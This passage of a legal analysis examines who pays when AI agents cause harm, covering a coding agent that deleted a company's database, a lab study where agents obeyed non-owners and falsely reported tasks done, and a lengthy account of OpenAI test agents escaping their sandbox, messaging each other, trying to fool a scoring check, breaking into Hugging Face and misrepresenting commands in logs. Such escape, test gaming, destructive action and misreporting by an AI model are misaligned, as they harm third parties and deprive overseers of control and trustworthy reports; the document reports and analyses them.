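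Crane says in his defence that he paid for the best model available, gave it explicit rules and did what the vendors recommend. That may have been reasonable for a small company in April 2026. But he also argues that Cursor was unsafe by listing earlier accidents, including one in December 2025 in which an agent deleted files despite explicit instructions to stop. His customers could use the same list to argue that PocketOS should have foreseen the danger, which becomes easier to foresee as more deletions are widely reported.

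PocketOS would have trouble passing the cost on to Anysphere. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* make users "solely responsible" for the effects of a feature that runs code without human review. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had turned that feature on. The terms also exclude damages for lost profits and limit other claims to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. If the same terms applied in April, a customer paying $40 a month could recover at most $240. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits in cases of fraud, but PocketOS would have to prove that Anysphere knew its safety claims were false or did not care whether they were true.

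Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for keeping their own backups and rules out damages for lost data. Other damages cannot exceed a year's fees. These limits do not apply to gross negligence, which in California means failing to take even slight care or departing drastically from normal practice. PocketOS could argue that Railway knew an undo period was needed, since Railway's website had one. Railway could answer that it kept off-site copies and restored everything from them, and I expect that answer would succeed.

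If these terms applied to PocketOS, which may have agreed to different ones, Railway could also require it to cover outsiders' claims that arose from PocketOS's own negligence. If a rental firm sued Railway, PocketOS might therefore have to pay.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken. A court should give this list little weight, because the model wrote it after the deletion, when asked why it had acted, and it may not give the real cause. Logs of the agent's instructions and commands would be much better evidence.

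### When several people contribute to one harm

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in a laboratory. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to mislead, overload or break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to email, chat, files and a command line. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled its permissions, but other people could also message it.

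The paper presents eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished. The paper also describes attacks that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge emails.

In one case, a conflict arose over keeping some information confidential. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client without properly checking whether the information was gone. Suppose an outsider's request led to this and the owner missed a valuable order as a result. The owner had given the agent free use of the command line without setting up a way to delete single messages. The developer had trained a model that chose a drastic solution, and OpenClaw's makers had let that model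 act on a real mailbox. A different choice by any of the four might have prevented the loss, so a court could treat each choice as a cause.

The experiment cannot show how often such things happen, because the researchers were trying to cause them and had given the agents few restrictions. But Shapira and colleagues found that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. An operator who knows this has less excuse for relying on the agent to ask. In the IMDA group's hypothetical case, a court might ask why Alice had not blocked high-impact steps, or whether the seller of the assistant should have blocked them for her.

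### What California's AB 316 leaves open

Crane wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", and Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI". California's Civil Code section 1714.46, which AB 316 created, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from relying on such descriptions as a defence.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban does not create a new right to sue or set a standard of care, so a claimant must still prove every part of her case. Defendants keep all their other defences and can dispute causation and foreseeability. They can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

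If a Californian rental firm sued PocketOS, for example, PocketOS could not escape liability by saying that Cursor had acted alone. It could still argue that nobody would expect a token for web domains to delete a database, or that Railway should share the blame. The ban on blaming the agent might not cover Railway, which hosted the data and neither built nor used the agent. Even if it did, the statute would still allow Railway's complaint that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, because that is an argument about someone else's fault.

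The exception for foreseeability could partly restore the forbidden defence, because the stranger an agent's behaviour, the easier it is to argue that nobody could have predicted it. Much will depend on how broadly a court describes the danger. A software company could have predicted that a coding agent might run a destructive command, though hardly anyone could have predicted that this agent would find this token. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours claimants. Operators will also find it harder to call a break-in by an agent unforeseeable, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

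When several defendants are at fault, a California jury assigns each a percentage of the blame. The claimant can still collect all her financial losses from any one of them, and that defendant must then seek contributions from the others. For pain and suffering, each defendant pays only its own share. A claimant with large financial losses therefore has good reason to include a wealthy company in the lawsuit, even if a small operator was mostly to blame.

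### Regulators and official guidance

Regulators can act even when no single customer has lost enough to sue. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company can violate the ban without intending to deceive anyone. The FTC brought one of its AI cases against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The final order, issued in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a human lawyer.

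The problem in the DoNotPay case was the company's own advertising, so the case did not address what happens when an agent invents a false promise that nobody at the company approved. In Britain, the business would be responsible for such a promise under the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement is not binding, so its influence on private claims will depend on whether judges adopt its reasoning. In December 2019, a High Court judge accepted the taskforce's view that crypto-assets are property, about a month after the taskforce published it in an earlier statement.

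### Can the operator pay?

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, written for people who price insurance, treats it as settled that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner. That overlooks owners who took reasonable care. Even an operator that is clearly liable may be unable to pay for the loss, and its insurance may not cover it.

Many businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers injuries and damage to physical property. The standard American policy does not count electronic data as physical property, so it would probably not have helped PocketOS. A company in its position would need cyber insurance or errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes that cost clients money.

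Some insurers are also excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which rules out claims arising from almost any use of AI. Insurers have reason to worry, because one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. Not every policy has these exclusions, so an operator has to read its own to know whether it covers an agent's mistake.

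An uninsured operator can pay only from its own assets. It may owe its customers their full loss but be able to recover only a few hundred dollars from its suppliers under their contracts. If a small company goes bankrupt as a result, customers who win in court can still collect almost nothing.

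## When must the company that built the model answer for it?

A developer usually has to pay for harm its model causes only if the victim proves that the developer was careless or that the model was a defective product. Both are hard to prove from outside the company. From December 9, 2026, new EU rules make it easier for private individuals to prove a defect. The United States still relies mostly on general tort and consumer law, and lawmakers there disagree about whether that is enough.

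### What counts as careless

American judges often treat reasonable care as a comparison of costs. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Under his test, a barge owner is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

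Suppose a developer's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks a year. Once in every 100,000 tasks, an agent does something that costs an outsider $50,000, such as deleting a company's records. The developer should expect ten accidents and $500,000 of harm a year. For $300,000 a year, it could have a second model check risky commands before they run, which would prevent half of the accidents. The check would cost more than the $250,000 of harm it prevented, so under Hand's test the developer is not negligent if it leaves the check out.

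| | Cost of the check | Expected harm | Developer's cost under negligence | Victims' loss under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| With the check | $300,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 |

The ten victims get nothing under negligence, but under strict liability the developer owes them $500,000 however careful it was. The developer would still leave out the check, because adding it would raise the developer's total cost to $550,000. Strict liability in this example therefore moves the loss to the developer without making the agent any safer. The developer would probably charge about 50 cents more per task to cover the loss, and some users would stop giving the agent jobs that were barely worth the old price.

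Strict liability would begin to improve safety if the engineers could run the same check for $200,000. Installing it would then save the developer $50,000 a year, and nobody would have to sue first. Under negligence, leaving out the cheaper check would be careless, but a victim would have to find out that it existed, what it cost, and how often the agent fails, which only the developer has measured.

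Even then she might lose on causation. If the missing check would have stopped five of the ten accidents, and nobody can tell which five, each victim can show only a 50% chance that the developer's carelessness caused her loss. A civil court normally requires more than 50%, so all ten claims could fail even though the developer was plainly negligent. Courts have relaxed this rule in a few settings, but a claimant cannot count on a court doing so.

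Hand's test is also least useful for the largest risks, because nobody can reliably quantify the risk of a disaster that has never happened. And a developer can't pay out more than it owns, so a company worth $10 billion stands to lose no more from a lawsuit over a $100 billion disaster than from one over a $10 billion disaster. This is true under strict liability as well.

### When a model is a defective product

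American law already makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but for most claims about AI the liability is less strict than that suggests. The rule is strictest when one item leaves the factory different from the rest, such as a cracked bottle. Copies of a model are identical, so a claimant will normally have to attack the design. In many states she must then show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which raises the argument over the $300,000 check again. California law is more favorable to claimants, because once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

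She could also argue that the developer failed to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. Developers publish long accounts of their models' failures partly for this reason. A warning helps less when the victim is a stranger who never used the model and had no reason to read it.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot or an agent is a product, since product liability law developed around physical goods. Florida raised the question in June 2026 when it sued OpenAI over harm that it blames on ChatGPT. Two of the suit's ten counts allege product liability, which The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls the most consequential part of the case. Two more allege negligence. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, an unusual step that would make the company's managers more concerned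 about their own ability to pay than about the company's.

Product liability fits the Florida allegations better than it fits most accidents with agents, because the allegations include injuries to people. American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, such as the business a company loses over a weekend because an agent deleted its bookings.

A different form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A court could extend it to testing models that can hack, if the court found that the tests remained highly dangerous even with reasonable care. But the rule developed for physical harm, and a judge would have to be bold to apply it to stolen data. The rule would almost certainly not cover an ordinary assistant that books restaurant tables.

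### The EU's new product rules

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces those rules for products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. The revised directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers, while American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The preamble mentions AI systems by name. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

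A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that the behaviour causes. A developer will therefore find it hard to defend itself by saying that the agent's behaviour was unexpected.

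The victim can sue both the company that made the finished product and the company that made a defective component. If a small firm builds an assistant on a large developer's model, the model is probably a component, so she may be able to sue the developer even without a contract with it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or authorised representative. None of these companies can use contract terms to exclude or limit what it owes her, so a cap like the one in Anysphere's terms would not affect her claim.

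She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to prove the opposite.

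With these presumptions, a claimant doesn't have to pinpoint what went wrong inside a model, a task some members of the IMDA group thought almost impossible. For example, if an assistant told to tidy a folder deleted every file on the computer, the malfunction would be obvious and the developer would have to explain it.

The directive is much narrower about who can claim and for what. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes do not count. A family whose agent deleted its photographs could claim, but PocketOS and the rental firms could not. Nor could the shopper with six wrong water filters, because she lost only money.

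Developers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove it. This defence could become the main dispute in AI cases. A developer will argue that no existing test would have revealed the model's faulty behaviour, and the claimant will reply that researchers had been publishing examples of it for years.

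The starting date excludes many products. A model that went on sale in November 2026 remains under the 1985 rules unless the developer later changes it substantially. An update can count as such a change, and courts will have to decide how much retraining makes a model a new product.

Member states must also write the directive into national law by December 9. Germany's cabinet, for instance, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace an act from 1989. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. The court would have to interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as that law's wording allowed.

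In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's carelessness had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by an AI agent therefore have to rely on national rules, which differ from country to country.

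### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI and were not on the market. They ran mainly on a research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI was the developer, operator and user, so it could not blame a customer.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a short piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no uncontrolled connection to the internet, but they could install software through an internal service that they all shared.

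According to OpenAI, agents in training had begun using that service in May to leave notes for one another, and by May 26 some had exploited it to reach the internet. One of the company's teams noticed at about the same time. On June 26, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The service crashed on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

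On July 8 the agents found a new way to leave messages. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had done it and disqualify them.

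As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents still spent days looking for ways to fool it, and one assigned tasks to hundreds of others. About 700 agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR believes they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of the live service, obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day that its agents were probably responsible, and announced the incident on July 21.

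In July, Fortune suggested that the models might not have seen their actions as cheating. METR later read the agents' reasoning and found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned task, which makes Fortune's suggestion hard to believe. OpenAI may well be right to call the agents' actions "unintended", in the sense that the company did not want them.

METR's evidence is good but incomplete. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what METR published. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agent had at least once made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. These falsifications were small, but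 they would complicate a trial that relied on the logs.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. On November 16, 2026, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

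The complaint rejects talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, was flawed. The company's own chronology supports much of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led to a faster response.

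OpenAI can reply that it did respond in July. It repaired the service before restarting the tests, and the agents then got out through a different, previously unknown flaw. This is a fair defence for the particular route they took, but a weaker one for the general danger, which staff had seen at least twice. OpenAI has also concluded that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It had to let the agents hack for the test, but it could still have monitored them.

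The state also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That would make the July attack look like part of a pattern, although the figure alone does not show how serious the other incidents were. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering his subpoenas largely with published material.

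The state and OpenAI disagree about how and when the company learned it had lost control, which could matter at trial. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected the activity itself and then told Hugging Face. The state's version would mean that OpenAI's monitoring failed completely for more than a week, while OpenAI's would mean that it failed for slightly less time before detecting the activity.

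To win its unfair competition claim, the state has to show that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. Deception may be the easiest to prove. OpenAI had assured people that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, and the state can compare those statements with what happened in May and June. The state does not have to find a customer who relied on them.

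Public nuisance will be harder to prove. The state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a river or a road. A break-in at one company's servers looks like a private wrong, so the state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger every computer connected to the internet. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before, including against companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous. But in that case the paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI will say that it has fixed the problem.

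California wants a court order against the unfair practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

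The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted every misleading statement that reached the public, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted misleading communications one by one. A court order against OpenAI would probably matter more to the state than any penalty, because it could dictate how the company tests its models.

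OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Sharing a problem with the whole industry does not excuse a company for handling it carelessly, but it may help OpenAI argue that it met the usual standard of care.

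The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta defended the lawsuit in his weekly newsletter the following weekend, repeating that the company "disregarded red flags". Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal answer is unlikely to be due before mid-December. Under AB 316, OpenAI will not be able to argue that the agents caused the harm on their own.

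### Hacking that nobody intended

If a person had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, prosecutors would have charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US statute against unauthorised access to computers. Its hacking offences require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly. Under some of them, a hacker can be guilty even if he caused damage by accident, but he must still have meant to get in.

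The Act works well when a criminal tells an agent to steal passwords, because the criminal intends the theft, but it works badly when OpenAI's staff start a test and the agents decide to attack another company. A corporation can commit a federal crime through its employees if they act within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. OpenAI could therefore have become a criminal defendant if seven hundred employees had knowingly broken into a competitor's servers to improve a test score. Seven hundred agents doing the same could not have made it one, because they are not employees and the law does not recognise their intentions.

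Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they must prove the same intent. The Act also bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. Congress wrote this rule to protect companies from suits over ordinary bugs, and it now also protects developers whose programs attack people.

That leaves ordinary negligence, which also has a gap. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor who studies AI liability, argues that some harmful acts by AI would leave nobody liable. An agent might do something that would be a crime or a tort if a human did it, even though no human intended it and everyone involved took reasonable care. If the model developer, the seller of the assistant and Alice herself were all careful, the cloud company would bear the cost of her agent's break-in.

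The law professor Paul Ohm likewise told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that existing law does not deal well with computer crimes that lack human intent, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, believe that existing liability law is enough. The Hugging Face attack partly supports their view. California found two legal theories without a new statute, and a negligence claim over the attack would have plenty of evidence of missed warnings. Courts can also apply a general duty of care to agents as they change, while a statute about today's agents may be out of date by the time courts interpret it.

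But this argument is persuasive only where someone was careless. It doesn't cover the ten victims in the arithmetic above, who were left with $500,000 of losses even though the developer behaved reasonably. It is also weak when the loss is purely financial and the victim has no contract with the developer. People can reasonably think that victims should bear such losses, as they do in many other accidents, but that is a decision about who pays, and calling the present law sufficient hides that decision.

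Strict liability would close Weil's gap by making the developer pay. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary tort liability with two other approaches. The first gives developers immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This might prevent some harm but would leave more victims without compensation. The second is a no-fault fund that compensates people quickly, regardless of who was to blame. In the example, a levy of 50 cents on each of the million tasks would cover the expected losses. But if every developer paid the same levy, those with safer agents would subsidise the rest.

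### Three bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed three repairs, each aimed at a different obstacle.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend the CFAA so that developers and operators could face criminal charges and civil claims over hacking by AI agents. As 葉 describes the bill, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

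The bill's rule for developers would largely remove the problem of intent. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might hack, since it was testing how well they did it, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. But imprisoning someone for what he should have known is severe, and courts might read the rule narrowly. The bill's rule for operators is more lenient because it requires actual knowledge, so Alice would probably be safe.

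Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced a product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. It would also create a federal right to sue when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. If it passed, claimants such as Florida would no longer have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product.

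Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposes the bill as a threat to American AI and the wider economy. It quotes a provision that makes developers liable for harm caused by a "failure to exercise reasonable care", a standard close to existing negligence law. The provision would give claimants a clearer way to sue under federal law, but a developer that had reasonably left out the $300,000 check would still win.

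The CLAIM Act, proposed by the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to bring claims against AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It could help outsiders such as PocketOS's car rental customers only if it covers purely financial loss.

| Proposal | Obstacle it addresses | What could still defeat a claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
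| AI Agent Accountability Act | The CFAA requires a human to have intended the hacking | The developer had reasonable safeguards; the operator did not know | In the Senate since about October 1, 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Courts may not treat AI as a product | The developer took reasonable care, at least under the provision on care | In the Senate since September 2025 |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties have difficulty suing developers | Depends on the final text | Draft that Trahan released on October 7, 2026 |

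The Hawley–Murphy bill fits the July attack best, because it covers developers whose agents hack someone without being told to. It would leave part of Weil's gap open, because developers with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. Lawmakers may have chosen that limit deliberately. A rule that made developers pay for every break-in would be simpler for victims but much harder to pass.

Even the more modest version faces opposition. Hawley's position is at odds with much of his own party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). None of the three proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

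## Can a website enforce its rules against an agent?

A website can block an AI agent it detects, or suspend the account the agent uses, without going to court. Winning a lawsuit against the company that makes the agent is much harder. In August 2026, a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under US hacking law against Perplexity, which makes the Comet shopping agent. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, but they are mainly a contract with its own customers, whom it would rather not punish.

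### What an account holder agrees to

Terms of service are a contract between a website and the person who opens an account. American courts generally enforce them if the site displayed them clearly and the person did something to show agreement, such as ticking a box. If she gives her password to a program, she is still the account holder, so the site can normally treat the program's breaches as hers. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), she is probably bound even if the program ticked the box for her.

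GitHub, where programmers store and share code, allows "machine accounts" that perform only automated tasks, but it does not let bots register accounts themselves. Under its terms, a human has to set up the machine account, accept the terms on its behalf and supply a valid email address. That person is responsible for what the account does, even if several people direct it.

The rule nominally gives GitHub a person to hold responsible. GitHub can always close the account, but it may be unable to find the owner, because an email address proves very little about who she is. The rule also doesn't settle what she owes to outsiders, such as another programmer whose work her machine account deletes.

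Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves in its store. Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, relied on that rule in his October 31 letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025). Amazon began blocking Meta's personal assistant, Muse, on September 20, 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that shoppers who had sent Muse to the store saw a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent". The popup cited conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

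A site can respond to a breach by suspending the account, suing for breach of contract, or both. Suspending the account costs it almost nothing. Suing the woman whose shopping agent ordered six wrong water filters would be pointless, because the store would have to prove what it lost when the agent failed to identify itself, and the order brought in $190. A store with a serious objection to an agent will therefore want to sue the company behind it.

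### Amazon sues Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, were in dispute before Comet existed. In November 2024 Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was buying goods for subscribers through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers could have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled on terms.

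In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which works in the customer's own Amazon account. Browsers send websites a short text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active, and Amazon says Comet was disguised as Google Chrome.

In August 2025 Amazon blocked Comet. Kaba wrote that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around the block. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string for that purpose.

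Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the CFAA and a similar California statute. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity a trespasser and argued that using "code rather than a lockpick" made no legal difference, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that threatened its advertising and upselling. Amazon has money at stake because Comet does not show shoppers the sponsored products that Amazon charges sellers to display (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*).

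On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had told the parties beforehand that it was a close call. She found strong evidence of unauthorised access even though the customers had given permission, and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out and destroy the Amazon data they had obtained.

Perplexity asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order later proved wrong. She refused because she had too little information to estimate the losses related to this one use of Comet (PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*). But she delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit then suspended the order, which allowed Comet to continue shopping.

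### Who "accessed" Amazon?

The part of the CFAA that Amazon relied on applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A company that sues must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Chesney accepted that Amazon had spent far more than that, much of it on staff time to detect and block Comet. The appeal turned on the word "accesses", and so on the route that the data took:

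1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item. Comet runs on her own computer and requests the page from Amazon, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. Comet carries out the instructions on the user's computer, which sends the next request to Amazon.

Amazon's servers therefore deal only with the user's computer, and Perplexity chooses the next step without connecting to the store directly. The judges took their clearest description of this arrangement from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the EFF, a digital rights group, filed in support of Perplexity together with Firefox's maker, Mozilla, and three other organisations.

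The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4, 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that "whoever" means a person or a company. He reasoned that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool and so cannot itself access anything. He then applied *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. He concluded that, on these facts, the user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

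Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and its words mean the same in a civil case. If Perplexity's access to Amazon had been a crime, prosecutors might have treated the customers who requested it as accomplices. Smith doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people for using a browser to buy things. This is the most persuasive part of the opinion, since Amazon's reading would have covered people who had no idea they were doing anything wrong.

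Smith's treatment of the California statute is weaker. The statute also covers a person who "causes" a computer "to be accessed", and a company whose servers determine the next click seems to cause the requests that follow. Smith accepted that California's definition of access might be broader, but answered only that the user was still the person accessing the computer, and another court could reasonably disagree.

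At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung had suggested an analogy in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, as Stockopedia reported. Under the panel's ruling, the customer is more like someone who walks into the store herself while Perplexity advises her by phone. That analogy is imperfect too, because the Assistant also navigates the site for her.

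### Why Facebook won and Amazon did not

Amazon's best precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that displayed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users who invited their friends to join, and it sent the invitations through Facebook with the users' permission. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its internet address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

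The court held that Power had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after the letter, because the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. It compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw him out and ban him even if his friend still wants him to have access. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

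Amazon had followed much the same steps as Facebook. It told Perplexity to stay out, blocked Comet, and sent a formal letter after Perplexity got around the block. Smith distinguished the earlier case mainly because the court had assumed that Power "accessed" Facebook and had discussed only whether it had permission. He also considered a 2022 case in which a district court rejected a CFAA claim by Meta, Facebook's owner, against BrandTotal, whose browser extension recorded what Facebook showed its users.

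| Case | What the software did | Which computer contacted the site | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) | Sent invitations through Facebook with users' permission | Power's | Power was liable for continuing after Facebook's letter |
| Meta v. BrandTotal (2022) | Recorded data that Facebook had already sent to users | The user's | The court declined to extend liability to this |
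| Amazon v. Perplexity (2026) | Read pages and moved through the store | The user's | Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had access |

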